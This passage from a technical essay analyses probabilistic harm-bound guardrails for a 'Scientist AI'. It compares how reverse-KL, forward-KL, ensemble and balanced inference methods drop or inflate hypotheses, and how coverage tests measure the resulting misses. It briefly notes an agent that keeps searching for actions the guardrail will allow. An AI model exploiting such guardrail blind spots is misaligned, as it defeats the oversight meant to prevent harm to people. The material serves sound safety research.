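A bias towards spurious hypotheses does the least harm while the system is still collecting candidates, because a bad candidate then uses only the computing time needed to check it and delays no action. Suppose a check reliably settles whether a hypothesis is plausible, and a needless rejection is 10,000 times as bad as running the check. If a wrongful permission is 1,000 times as bad as a needless rejection, checking is worthwhile for any candidate with more than a one in ten million chance of being plausible. Adding a candidate to the plausible set unchecked is worthwhile only if that chance is above about one in 1,000.

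Some hypotheses will remain doubtful even after the system checks them against both the prior and the data, for instance when it can't calculate their likelihood precisely. An average can include such a hypothesis with reduced weight. If there is a 1% chance that its probability should be 0.08, and otherwise it should be almost zero, the average can give it a probability of 0.0008. A maximum has to include it fully or leave it out, so comparing the harm from each error and limiting needless rejections matter most when the bound uses a maximum.

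The decision rule also has to cover the agent's whole run. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the threshold for a single release from the risk allowed for the full deployment, and suggest dividing the total among the releases. If the total is a 1% chance of harm over 100 actions, an equal split allows each action at most 0.01%. An approximation that is accurate enough for a 1% threshold may be too crude for a 0.01% threshold.

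The preference therefore depends on the stage, on the number the guardrail uses and on the cost of a rejection:

- **While collecting candidates,** prefer spurious hypotheses to dropped ones, as long as the system checks each candidate before using it.
- **When the guardrail uses the average and tests can show that ε is well below the threshold,** aim for accuracy, and put the caution into the threshold.
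- **When the guardrail uses the maximum, or ε may exceed the threshold,** keep a doubtful hypothesis if its chance of being plausible is above R/(L + R). Stop when needless rejections reach the rate that operators will tolerate.
- **When rejecting an action is itself dangerous, or that limit leaves out hypotheses that are worth keeping,** neither preference makes the guardrail sufficient. Someone has to review the action, test it on a small scale or keep the agent away from that kind of decision.

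## Choosing an inference method by the error it tends to make

Developers who know which error they would rather risk can choose a training method that leans that way. Many methods adjust a network until some measure of the difference between q and p is as small as possible, and the measure puts a price on each error. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which appeared earlier as the rate at which coin throws separate two hypotheses. It isn't symmetric, so there are two versions:

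reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(H) × ln(q(H) / p(H))

forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(H) × ln(p(H) / q(H))

Reverse and forward KL are both zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and both are measured in nats. Reverse KL weights each hypothesis by its probability under q, whereas forward KL uses its probability under p.

### What each version charges for the two errors

The running example gives these prices, in nats, if the other hypotheses keep their proportions:

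| Error in q | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| C falls from 0.08 to one in a million | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| S rises from one in a million to 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.11 |

When C's probability falls to one millionth, A and B each grow by a factor of 1/0.92, whose logarithm is 0.083. Reverse KL is almost exactly this amount, because it weights C's large log ratio by only one millionth. Forward KL weights C by 0.08, so C adds 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.000001) ≈ 0.90, and A and B subtract about 0.08. For S, reverse KL is the larger of the two. S adds 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.000001) ≈ 1.15 to it, and the other hypotheses subtract about 0.09. Forward KL comes almost entirely from the tenth of their probability that the other hypotheses lose.

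Suppose a network is too limited to match p and has to make one of these two errors. Training on reverse KL makes it drop C, and training on forward KL makes it admit S. This is why statisticians call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. Dropping C makes the guardrail too lenient about action 1, and admitting S makes it too strict about action 2.

Neither version of KL divergence depends on harm. Dropping A would increase the reverse KL divergence by 0.97 nats but leave both harm bounds unchanged. Dropping C would increase it by only a twelfth as much but lower the harm bound for action 1 by 0.39.

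### Why a low reverse-KL loss says little about a dropped hypothesis

If q drops hypotheses with a total posterior probability of m and keeps the rest in proportion, reverse KL rises by −ln(1 − m). Dropping a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.001 therefore raises it by about 0.001 nats, too little to notice in a training curve.

A developer who knew the reverse KL could work backwards from it to limit how much of the posterior q could have dropped. A value of 0.01 would mean that q has dropped at most about 1%. Even that would be weak reassurance with a cut-off of 0.00005, because the missing 1% could include 200 plausible hypotheses.

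The developer doesn't know the reverse KL. Training minimises the average of ln q(H) − ln(prior × likelihood) over hypotheses drawn from q, which equals the reverse KL minus the logarithm of the unknown denominator in Bayes' rule. If q leaves out C, the loss levels off 0.083 above its lowest possible value, and a developer who doesn't know that value will think training has succeeded.

Reverse KL also provides only a weak gradient for raising C's probability once it is very low. Suppose the network assigns each hypothesis a score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. When C's probability is one in a million, a small increase in its score reduces forward KL about 7,000 times as fast as it reduces reverse KL.

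### Reverse KL can lose a mode that the network is able to represent

*A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) shows that a more flexible network may not solve the problem, so the network's limits may not be the only cause. The paper applies variational inference (fitting q by minimising reverse KL) to about the simplest distribution with two modes, which has two round bell-shaped peaks in two dimensions, one holding a third of the probability and the other two thirds.

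One of their networks was a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and can represent both peaks. It kept both when the peaks were 5 standard deviations apart, but at a separation of 6.2 it began to form two clouds and ended with one. They then replaced the flow with a mixture of two bell curves, which could match the target exactly. In one run, one curve settled on a peak and the weight of the other shrank to zero. In another, they fixed the weights at the correct values, and both curves moved to the same peak.

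Their analysis of the mixture explains these failures. The exact answer still has the lowest reverse KL, but once the peaks are far enough apart, training can also settle with both bells close to one peak. The starting position determines which outcome it reaches. When the peaks are widely separated, each bell moves to the peak on its own side of the midpoint. Two bells with independent random starts would begin on the same side about half the time, and then training misses the other peak.

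These problems are small and smooth, and they involve points on a plane rather than hypotheses about the world. But the same cause of error applies to such hypotheses. Soletskyi and colleagues point out that the loss uses only samples from q, so training can miss a mode completely. The flow's behaviour also suggests that a network may represent a hypothesis early in training and lose it later. As a precaution, developers can save the hypotheses that appear during training and check them against the data at the end.

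Soletskyi and colleagues mention several remedies that other researchers proposed. One is annealing, which usually means starting from a flattened target and gradually sharpening it. Another adds a term to the loss that is lower when q gives high probability to approximate samples from p, which in effect mixes in some forward KL.

### When the family of distributions is too simple

Mean-field inference is a common form of variational inference that treats every variable as independent of the others and takes little compute. Under this assumption, the answer with the lowest reverse KL can itself be collapsed, so better training doesn't help.

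Suppose the posterior for the chemical plant gives nearly half its probability to "the seal stiffens and the valve sticks", nearly half to "neither happens", and one millionth to each of the two mixed cases. If q treats the seal and the valve as independent and gives each a 50% chance of failing, all four combinations get 25%. The reverse KL divergence is then about 5.9 nats, mostly because q puts half its probability on the mixed cases. Keeping just one of the two likely cases gives a divergence of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the best mean-field approximation drops the other.

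Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that this happens whenever two modes are far enough apart along two coordinates. Their theorem limits how much probability the neglected mode can keep. If two equal modes each have no more than a millionth of their probability outside their own corner, and mean-field inference could represent either one alone, the neglected mode gets less than 0.3%. If the modes are completely separate and unequal, the best mean-field approximation ignores the smaller one, so it would probably drop C, which has 8% of the posterior.

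They also propose an alternative, rotational variational inference, which first rotates the coordinates and then treats the rotated variables as independent. In the plant, one rotated variable could stand for "the cold affects the equipment", and a two-peaked distribution over that variable can cover both possibilities.

Sheng and colleagues compared the methods on two posteriors, each with two equal modes. One came from 1,000 simulated observations and the other from the durations of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The table shows the average probability in the smaller mode over five runs.

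| Posterior | Exact value | Mean-field | Rotational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.267 |
| Old Faithful | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.302 |

The rotational method kept both modes in every run, although it also minimises reverse KL. The gain came entirely from the richer family of distributions. But the method gave the smaller mode little more than half of its proper probability. An error of the same relative size would lower C from 0.08 to about 0.043, below the cut-off of 0.05. Sheng and colleagues leave a general remedy for more than two modes to future work.

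In both tests, the two modes were the same model with its labels swapped. They made identical predictions, so losing one would not have changed a harm bound.

### What forward KL requires

Forward KL penalizes losing C ten times as heavily, which makes it appealing for a harm bound, but it is hard to estimate. It is an average over p, so estimating it requires samples from the exact posterior, and a system that could draw those samples wouldn't need q.

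Neural posterior estimation avoids this problem by using simulation. It draws a parameter value from the prior, runs a simulator with it, and records the resulting data. The parameter value is then an exact sample from the posterior given those data. The method repeats this many times and trains a network to give high probability to the parameter value that produced each data set. This training minimises forward KL, averaged over the simulated data sets, without calculating a likelihood.

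When the method samples whole hypotheses instead of parameter values, it has the same problem as exploratory sampling from the prior, because it almost never draws a long one. The theoretical penalty of 0.83 nats then never enters the loss, so it doesn't stop the long hypothesis from being dropped.

A low forward KL doesn't guarantee much about a plausible set either. If q gives C a probability of 0.049 instead of 0.08, the forward KL is only about 0.009 nats, but C drops out of the plausible set. Lowering a hypothesis from 0.001 to one in a million gives a forward KL of about 0.006 nats. Forward KL heavily penalizes dropping a hypothesis with a fair share of the posterior, but most hypotheses near a low cut-off have very little.

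### A forward-KL objective can still give overconfident answers

Hermans and colleagues measured how often methods meet their one-sided standard for being conservative, described earlier. They tested neural posterior estimation and six other methods on seven problems, including particle collisions, an epidemic, predators and prey, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each method, they counted how often its regions contained the true parameter values, using at least 5,000 new cases for methods trained once for all data and 300 for the rest.

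Every method, including neural posterior estimation with its forward-KL objective, was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with small budgets, but a large budget did not always prevent it.

This is consistent with the arithmetic above, which assumes exact forward KL. A network trained on 1,024 simulations minimises an estimate of that KL, and can do well on those simulations by concentrating too tightly around the values it has seen. Delaunoy (2024) explains the overconfidence similarly in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*. When data are scarce, many networks fit them equally well but disagree about new cases, and a single network doesn't capture that disagreement. The objective also averages over all simulated data sets, so a network can be accurate on most of them and badly wrong on the one that matters.

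Sequential methods did especially badly when few simulations were available, even though they were designed for that situation. They work in rounds, using each round's approximation to decide where to simulate next. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an early approximation that wrongly excludes a region keeps later simulations away from it, so the error grows with each round. A network that trains only on hypotheses it has generated itself can have the same problem.

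Methods trained once for all data also took much less processor time to check. Evaluating one of them on the common problems took about 200 days, compared with 2,800 for the methods that start afresh for each data set. That is a reason to prefer the trained-once methods for a guardrail, even where the others learn faster.

Each of these problems involved inferring at most three parameters. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results with more parameters, which is reasonable, but their study didn't test it. An overconfident region may also still contain every mode and be too narrow around each one. The results are therefore good evidence that a forward-KL objective doesn't ensure caution, but weaker evidence about how often it drops a whole hypothesis.

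### Ensembles

The easiest remedy is to train several networks independently and average their posteriors. In experiments by Hermans and colleagues, the credible regions from ensembles of five consistently contained the true values more often than those from single networks did on average, though some ensembles were still overconfident. Larger ensembles did better on the one problem where the researchers varied ensemble size. Training each network on a different random resample of the data did not always help, possibly because each then had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

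Averaging an ensemble's probabilities is not the best way to compute a harm bound, because the average can exclude a hypothesis that most of the networks have right. Suppose three of five networks give C its correct probability of 0.08 and the other two give it 0. The average is 3 × 0.08/5 = 0.048, which is below the cut-off.

The alternative is to form a plausible set from each network and take the union of the sets. C then survives if any network keeps it. If each of the five networks independently drops C with probability 0.2, all five drop it only about 0.03% of the time. But a spurious hypothesis also enters the combined set if any network admits it. If each network independently admits one with probability 0.1, the combined set contains at least one about 41% of the time, so the system should check the new members against the prior and the data.

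The 0.03% figure assumes that the networks miss hypotheses independently, which is optimistic. Networks with the same design, training data and hypothesis generator will tend to miss the same ones. If none of the networks trained on C, adding a sixth network is unlikely to help.

### Balanced training

Balanced training builds the caution into the objective. Delaunoy and his co-workers first developed it for neural ratio estimation, in which a classifier learns to tell two sorts of pair apart. In a genuine pair, the hypothesis generated the data. In a mismatched pair, the hypothesis and the data come from separate draws. Let d be the probability that a perfect classifier gives to "genuine". Then

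posterior / prior = d / (1 − d).

With a prior of 0.25, A has a ratio of 2.48, so d is about 0.71. C has a ratio of 0.32, so d is about 0.24.

A classifier is balanced if its average output on genuine pairs and its average output on mismatched pairs add up to 1. The perfect classifier is balanced, and so is one that always outputs 0.5, which is equivalent to ignoring the data and returning the prior.

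If d* is the output of any balanced classifier, Delaunoy proves that:

- the average of d/d* over genuine pairs is at least 1;
- the average of (1 − d)/(1 − d*) over mismatched pairs is at least 1.

The proof uses KL again. If we add a pair's probabilities under the genuine and mismatched processes and multiply the sum by d*, balance makes the result a proper probability distribution. The KL from the genuine pairs to this distribution is the average of ln(d/d*). This can't be negative, so the average of d/d* is at least 1. The same argument works for mismatched pairs.

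A balanced classifier tends to be less certain than a perfect one, and its posterior tends to lie between the prior and the exact posterior. This holds only on average, so a balanced classifier can still be overconfident on a particular data set.

Developers enforce the condition by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a weight λ times the squared departure from balance. With λ = 100, the balanced version was conservative on average on all six problems Delaunoy reports, at every simulation budget from 1,024 to 131,072. The ordinary version was often overconfident, especially with fewer simulations.

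Balancing can lose information. With few simulations, the balanced posteriors gave less probability to the true values than unbalanced ones did, though the gap closed as the number of simulations grew. Too strong a penalty removes the information altogether. On the particle-collision problem with 1,024 simulations, the estimates became conservative at a penalty weight λ of about 25 and began to collapse to the prior at about 1,000.

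### Where a pull towards the prior is not cautious

In the running example, we can imitate the effect by averaging the exact posterior with the prior, giving the prior a weight of 20%. If each of the four hypotheses has a prior of 0.25, C rises from 0.08 to 0.114, which puts it safely inside the plausible set. S rises to just over 0.05, which puts it in the set too, and the bound for action 2 rises to 0.90.

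The same mixture would lower the probability of a hypothesis that started out improbable but gained support from the data. If C took 100 bits to write down and the data raised its probability to 0.08, the mixture would reduce it to 0.064. In the problems Delaunoy studied, the prior is spread over a range of parameter values, so moving the posterior towards it widens the posterior. When the prior favours short hypotheses, the same move shifts probability to simple accounts of the world. Those needn't include the one that predicts harm, and the true account of a complicated plant is probably long. Balanced training therefore won't necessarily make a harm bound err on the safe side.

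*Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to neural posterior estimation and found the results conservative on most problems. On Two Moons, however, every algorithm tested was overconfident, with or without balancing. The Two Moons posterior has two separate crescents. One artificial problem can't establish a rule, but this one most resembles a posterior with a mode that a method could drop, so this failure matters more for a guardrail than the successes do.

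Normalizing flows also had trouble meeting the balance condition on two problems at low budgets. A flow has to learn the prior, whereas ratio estimation takes it as given. Starting the flow close to the prior reduced the trouble.

When only a few simulations are available, Delaunoy and his colleagues use Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over the network's weights and average the answers of many networks sampled from it. They designed the starting distribution so that this average matches the simulator's prior before any training. With as few as about ten simulations, the results were conservative or only slightly overconfident. However, these networks could need several orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to give equally informative answers. Weakening the influence of the starting distribution made the answers somewhat more informative but also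 somewhat more overconfident.

Delaunoy judged at the end of 2024 that none of these methods guarantees caution for a particular observation. He also wrote that scientists were not yet using the more conservative methods.

### Language models and generative flow networks

A Scientist AI has to write its hypotheses out, so developers might build it from a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments above did not test such models, but the objective shows what to expect. This kind of training often maximises

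average reward − τ × KL(q‖base),

where "base" is the model before reinforcement learning and τ sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model to it. If the base model matches the prior, the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood and τ is 1, the objective equals a constant minus KL(q‖p). Maximising it is the same as minimising reverse KL, so the model can lose C in the way described above.

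A smaller τ causes a different problem, because it exaggerates the differences between hypotheses. The best possible q is then proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/τ). With τ = 0.5 and equal priors, the target for A, B and C is about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.013. C is outside the plausible set even if training reaches this target exactly, and switching to forward KL would not help, because both directions of KL have the same target. The number of hypotheses such a model keeps therefore depends partly on τ, so developers have to check it as well as the direction of KL. A reward based on something other than likelihood, such as human approval, would give a target with no particular relation to the posterior.

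A generative flow network builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is prior times likelihood, the objects are hypotheses and the target is the posterior. A common loss squares the error

ln q(H) + ln Z − ln(prior × likelihood),

where Z is a constant that the network learns. The loss itself favours neither error. What matters is where the training hypotheses come from. If they all come from q, the expected gradient points in the same direction as that of reverse KL, and the network is prone to the same omissions.

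When C appears once in a million training draws, its squared error of about 129 adds only 0.00013 to the expected loss. The exploratory generator described earlier makes C appear once in 10,000 draws, which makes that contribution a hundred times as large. Developers who have such a generator can therefore reduce the risk of omission without changing the loss function.

### Matching the method to the bound

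A mass-covering method has a practical advantage for a harm bound because its mistakes are easier to find. Sampling exposes spurious hypotheses but not dropped ones. A sensible approach is to collect candidates with an ensemble or a mass-covering method, add others from exploratory search and published theories, and then score them all by prior times likelihood. Reverse KL is better suited to refining the probabilities of hypotheses that the system has already found and saved.

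| Method | Usual error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inference with reverse KL | Drops all but one of several distant modes | Strong: a proof, and the same result in every run on two posteriors (Sheng and colleagues) |
| Flexible network with reverse KL | May drop a mode, depending on distance and starting point | Moderate: analysis and experiments with two-peaked targets (Soletskyi and colleagues) |
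| Neural posterior estimation with forward KL | Admits spurious probability in theory, but can be overconfident in practice | Strong that overconfidence occurs, weak on lost modes (Hermans and colleagues) |
| Sequential methods | Overconfident, especially with few simulations | Strong for problems with up to three parameters (Hermans and colleagues) |
| Averaged ensemble of five | Less overconfident than a single network, with no guarantee | Moderate: consistent across the problems tested (Hermans and colleagues) |
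| Balanced training | Too cautious on most problems, overconfident on one with two modes | Moderate for a spread-out prior, untested for one that favours short hypotheses (Delaunoy; Delaunoy and colleagues) |
| Bayesian neural networks | Too cautious, and uninformative with few simulations | Limited: four test problems and one from cosmology (Delaunoy) |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Likely to drop hypotheses, more so when τ is small | Derivation from the objective only |
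| Generative flow network trained on its own samples | Likely to drop hypotheses | Derivation from the objective only |

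## Testing whether plausible hypotheses are kept

To check whether a particular system has kept the hypotheses it should, a developer needs cases where they already know the true hypothesis. These cases have to come from simulated data, because real data don't come with that information. Knowing the method's usual error isn't enough to judge one particular system.

### The expected-coverage test

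Hermans and colleagues measured overconfidence with this procedure:

1. Draw a hypothesis T from the prior.
2. Simulate data from T.
3. Run the approximation on the data alone.
4. Choose a level, such as 95%, and build the smallest set of hypotheses that holds that share of q.
5. Record whether the set contains T.
6. Repeat with a new T, many times.

The share of cases in which the set contains T estimates the expected coverage at that level.

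This test doesn't require computing the exact posterior p. Drawing T from the prior and then data from T gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then T from p. For any dataset, T is therefore a random draw from p, so a set that holds 95% of p's probability contains T 95% of the time.

Suppose many of the simulated cases look like the running example, and q drops C in all of them. The 95% set is then A and B, which together have all of q's probability. But T is C in 8% of these cases, so the coverage is only 92%. The exact posterior's set would have included C, because A and B alone fall short of 95%, so it would have contained T almost every time.

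A plausible set chosen by the α rule has no stated level, but the developer can instead use the total probability that q gives to its members. In this example, q gives A and B a total of 100%, while the measured coverage is 92%.

### Reading a coverage plot

A coverage plot has the stated level on the horizontal axis and the measured coverage on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated method follows the diagonal. A method is conservative where its curve is on or above the diagonal and overconfident where it is below.

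A curve can cross the diagonal. In *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024) measured the coverage of networks that estimate the two parameters of a time-series model. The table gives their results for two training objectives.

| Stated level | Coverage with forward KL | Coverage with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.1% | 0.1% |
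| 75% | 75.3% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 92.6% | 4.0% |

The reverse-KL network's curve is far below the diagonal everywhere. The forward-KL network is conservative at 50% but overconfident at 95%, so a developer who looked only at the left half of its plot would miss the overconfidence. The right-hand end matters most for a harm bound, because a plausible set should hold nearly all of the probability. The plausible set in the running example holds more than 99.99%, but Hermans and colleagues measured nothing above 95%.

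### Passing without using the data

A network that returns the prior passes the coverage test because T is drawn from the prior. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, its 95% set would contain 973 of them in every case. To catch such a network, Hermans and colleagues recommend also measuring the information gained, which is the average of the log posterior minus the log prior at the true hypothesis. This average is zero for a network that returns the prior.

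Simulation-based calibration checking is a related test that can detect such a network directly. The developer chooses a test quantity, which is a number computed for each hypothesis. They then draw M hypotheses from q and count how many have a lower test quantity than T. If q is exact, T is one more draw from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to M is equally likely.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this check can detect a network that returns the prior, provided the test quantity depends on the data as well as the hypothesis. Many statisticians had believed it never could. The paper particularly recommends the likelihood as the test quantity. Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely at first and the data clearly identify the true one, T. An exact q then draws T every time, so all the likelihoods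 tie, and breaking ties at random puts T in the middle on average. A network that returns the prior draws a worse-fitting hypothesis three times in four, so T ranks above about 88% of the draws on average.

Even a well-designed check can only expose errors, and an approximation that passes is not necessarily better than one that fails. Delaunoy tested four methods for inferring gravity and drag from a simulated falling feather, using 1,000 simulated cases and the product of gravity and drag as the test quantity. Only neural ratio estimation passed at the 1% significance level, but neural posterior estimation, which clearly failed, was closer to the exact posterior by forward KL.

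### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

Suppose a developer tests a method on 10,000 simulated cases at the 95% level. The set of plausible hypotheses contains the true hypothesis in all 9,900 cases where that hypothesis predicts little harm, but in none of the 100 where it predicts serious harm. Coverage is 9,900/10,000 = 99%, so the method counts as conservative, although it failed in every case where a guardrail is needed.

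Plausible hypotheses can be dropped even without approximation error. If dangerous hypotheses have a prior of 1% and the data provide no evidence about them, a 95% set built from the exact posterior also leaves them out. Proposition 4.4 helps distinguish these misses from those caused by approximation, because it holds for each true hypothesis individually. If the posterior is exact and α is below δ × P(T), the plausible set misses T in at most a fraction δ of the data sets simulated from T. With α = 0.0004 and δ = 0.05, this bound applies to every hypothesis with a prior above 0.008. If all 100 dangerous cases came from such hypotheses, an exact posterior would miss at most about five on average, so 100 misses would have to come from q or the search at run time.

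Patel and colleagues write that correct average coverage is necessary but not sufficient for correct coverage in each case. A developer might therefore prefer to test only cases that resemble the real one. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Posterior SBC*, and *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) sets out the steps. The developer draws hypotheses from the approximate posterior for the real data, simulates further data from each, and reruns the approximation on the real and simulated data together. If the inference is sound, the hypothesis that produced the new data should look like a typical draw from the updated posterior.

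This check has a serious gap when used for a harm bound. The simulated truths come from q, so a hypothesis that q has dropped never produces any test data. The check could expose the omission only if the second run happened to restore the hypothesis. Delaunoy describes another compromise, in which a network learns to handle only data close to the real observation. The developer then tests it on hypotheses from a correspondingly narrowed prior. If an early approximation guides the narrowing, a dropped hypothesis can also fall outside the tested region.

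### When the simulator is wrong

The test can expose a hypothesis that the approximation underweights or the search misses, but not one that the hypothesis class lacks. Hermans and colleagues assume that the simulator matches reality, and Modrák and colleagues point out that calibration checking can't show whether it does. In the chemical plant, if no hypothesis in the class includes temperature, no simulated valve ever sticks in frost, so a system that can't represent C would get a perfect score.

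A developer can partly get round this by simulating from a richer class of models than the one the system uses. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes the check with two models, which can differ, one to generate the data and one to fit to them. The developer could simulate plants in which temperature matters and see how well a system that leaves temperature out of its models performs. This still only tests for complications that somebody has thought of.

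A prior that favours short hypotheses causes a similar problem, because the simulated truths will almost never be long. The developer has to pick some long hypotheses deliberately, for instance from engineers' reports, and keep the results for these separate. Combining them with the other results would give an average that no longer corresponds to the prior.

### A one-sided test for the harm bound

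A harm bound is high enough if the plausible set contains some hypothesis that predicts at least as much harm as the truth does. The test should therefore measure that:

1. Draw T and simulate data from it, as before.
2. Choose an action and calculate h(T), the probability of harm under the true hypothesis.
3. Run the whole system, including its search, to get the harm bound for that action.
4. Record a miss if the bound is below h(T).
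5. Report the miss rate separately for dangerous cases, meaning those in which h(T) exceeds the guardrail's threshold.

Bengio and colleagues made the same comparison in the bandit experiment, but with an exact posterior. With an approximate posterior, the test also measures the damage from dropped hypotheses.

Here are four possible results for action 1 when C is true, so h(T) is 0.40. D is a close variant of C. W is a spurious hypothesis that high pressure usually bursts the main pipe. Years of running at high pressure have refuted W.

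| Plausible set | Contains the truth? | Bound | Result of harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | 0.40 | pass |
| A, B, D | no | 0.45 | pass |
| A, B, W | no | 0.90 | pass |
| A, B | no | 0.01 | miss |

This test is easier to pass than the coverage test, because any set that contains the truth passes and a set that lacks it can pass too. Passing such a set is reasonable when it contains D, since D predicts harm for much the same reason as C and will probably also predict harm for similar actions.

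When W supplies the bound, the system passes by luck, because W doesn't involve frost and so gives no protection when someone proposes an action that is dangerous in frost at normal pressure. Improving the system may also make it fail the test. If the developer samples W from q, finds that it contradicts the data and removes it, the bound for action 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.01. The developer should therefore remove hypotheses that fail the data check before running the harm test, and record which hypothesis supplied each bound.

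A guardrail that always returns a bound of 1 also passes every time, so the miss rate means very little without the share of safe actions that the guardrail rejects.

Some misses don't change the guardrail's decision, because the bound is too low but still above the threshold. A developer interested only in decisions can instead count the dangerous actions the guardrail permits, though that count applies only to the threshold used.

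Random actions poorly represent an agent that keeps searching for actions the guardrail will allow. In a simulation, the developer knows h(T), so they can also search for and test the actions whose bound falls furthest below h(T).

Random sampling at run time causes some misses even when q is exact, but the rank argument from calibration checking limits how many. If the system draws M hypotheses from the exact posterior, the true hypothesis predicts more harm than all of them in at most 1 in M + 1 cases. For 30 draws, that is about 3.2%, so a significantly higher overall miss rate suggests an error in q. The limit applies only to the average over all cases. In the running example, 30 draws give a miss for action 1 in about 0.7% of all cases, but in about 8% of the cases where C is true.

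### How many tests are enough

If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With no misses in 300 tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million tests with no misses. If misses occur in n tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for one miss and 6.3/n for two.

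For a harm bound, n is the number of dangerous cases. If 1% of simulated cases are dangerous, it takes about 30,000 simulations to get 300 of them, and 300 million to get 3 million. The developer can calculate h(T) before running the approximation, so they can run it mainly on the dangerous cases and discard all but enough safe ones to measure needless rejections.

The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred versions of the frozen valve case give good evidence about frozen valves but little about anything else. If the developer retrains the system on the misses, the next round needs new cases, because the system may have learned the old ones.

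A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the developer tested several versions. A system with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss. If a developer tries 20 independent versions with that miss rate, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 63%. The developer should choose a version, then test it on cases that were not used to choose it.

### Why amortized methods are cheaper to test

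An amortized method trains one network that can handle any data set the prior might produce. Each further test takes one new simulation and one run of the network. A method fitted to a single data set must be refitted for every simulated case, often with new simulations and training.

Hermans and colleagues report totals of 200 processor days for the amortized networks and 2,800 for the other methods. These totals understate the difference, because they tested each amortized network on at least 5,000 cases and the other methods on only 300 for each simulation budget. Per case, the other methods took more than 200 times as much processor time. At that rate, 3 million cases would take about 28 million processor days. The number of simulations also grows with the number of cases, so a budget of 131,072 per posterior becomes about 39 million for 300 posteriors. For the astronomy problems, testing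 the non-amortized methods required too much computation to do at all.

Testing an amortized network measures the performance of the network that will be used. For a method fitted to one data set, the test measures how well the training procedure works on other data sets, but leaves the approximation for the real data untested.

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor on one fixed dataset. The Predictor can answer many queries, but it isn't amortized over datasets, so a full coverage test would require simulating a complete training set and training a new Predictor for every case. Even 300 repetitions would be impractical for a large network.

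Each query to the Predictor can include a context, which allows an easier test. The developer could simulate the plant's records as if C were true and supply them as context. If the system still finds no hypothesis that predicts harm, it has missed C. This tests how well the Predictor handles new evidence, but not whether it drew the right conclusions from its training data.

### When hypotheses are written in natural language

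These tests require simulating data from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is a computer program, the developer can run it. A hypothesis written in ordinary language, such as "The valve sticks in hard frost", is harder to simulate from because it doesn't specify how cold it has to be, how often the valve sticks or what the sensors would record. Someone has to add those details, and their choices affect how easy the true hypothesis is to find.

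Nobody appears to have published a coverage test for hypotheses that a system writes for itself in natural language, or a one-sided harm test for such a system, but recent work suggests some substitutes for the simulator.

The most straightforward tests use small problems whose exact posterior is known. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses KL divergence to compare the posteriors of language-model agents with exact ones. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior when the problem determined it, and stayed consistent over more than ten data points. This is encouraging for the updating step, but KL divergence is a poor way to detect whether an improbable hypothesis has been dropped.

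*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) comes closest to a coverage test. Its method starts from a declared list of meanings, converts a language model's probabilities for different wordings into probabilities for those meanings, and calibrates the result. In two controlled experiments with known posteriors, sets designed to cover 90% of new cases covered 94% and 90%. But someone has to write the list first, so the experiments don't show whether a model would propose a hypothesis missing from it.

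A second language model could act as the simulator by writing the records a plant would produce if a given hypothesis were true. This would take little work and would work for almost any hypothesis. But both models may have learned from similar text. If neither has learned to connect frost with valves, the simulated records will contain no sign of the connection, and the test will not reveal that the system left it out.

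Testing against real experimental results avoids the need for an accurate simulator. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) introduces a biology benchmark that scores the probability a model gives, before seeing the result, that an experiment will support a hypothesis. However, a supportive result doesn't establish that the hypothesis is the true one, and it gives no value of h(T) to compare with a bound. Developers also can't run harmful experiments to get dangerous cases.

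Past accidents could supply some test cases. The developer would give the system only the records from before an accident, ask for the harm bound on the action that led to it, and count a miss if the guardrail would have permitted that action. The system must not have seen the accident report during training, which is hard to ensure for a network trained on most published text. Permitting the action isn't always an error, since an action with a low probability of harm occasionally ends badly. Well-documented accidents with independent causes are also scarce. Even if a developer found 300 and the guardrail rejected the action every time, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 1%.

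## Turning measured coverage into a stated safety margin

The guardrail's threshold limits harm only when the harm bound is high enough. A developer who has measured how often the bound is too low therefore can't simply report the threshold as the remaining risk.

### The threshold plus the miss rate

Let t be the threshold, and let a miss be a case where the bound for an action is below h(T), the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. The guardrail permits an action only if its bound is at most t. If the action is not a miss, h(T) is therefore at most t too. If it is a miss, h(T) could be anything up to 1. Averaging over all permitted actions gives

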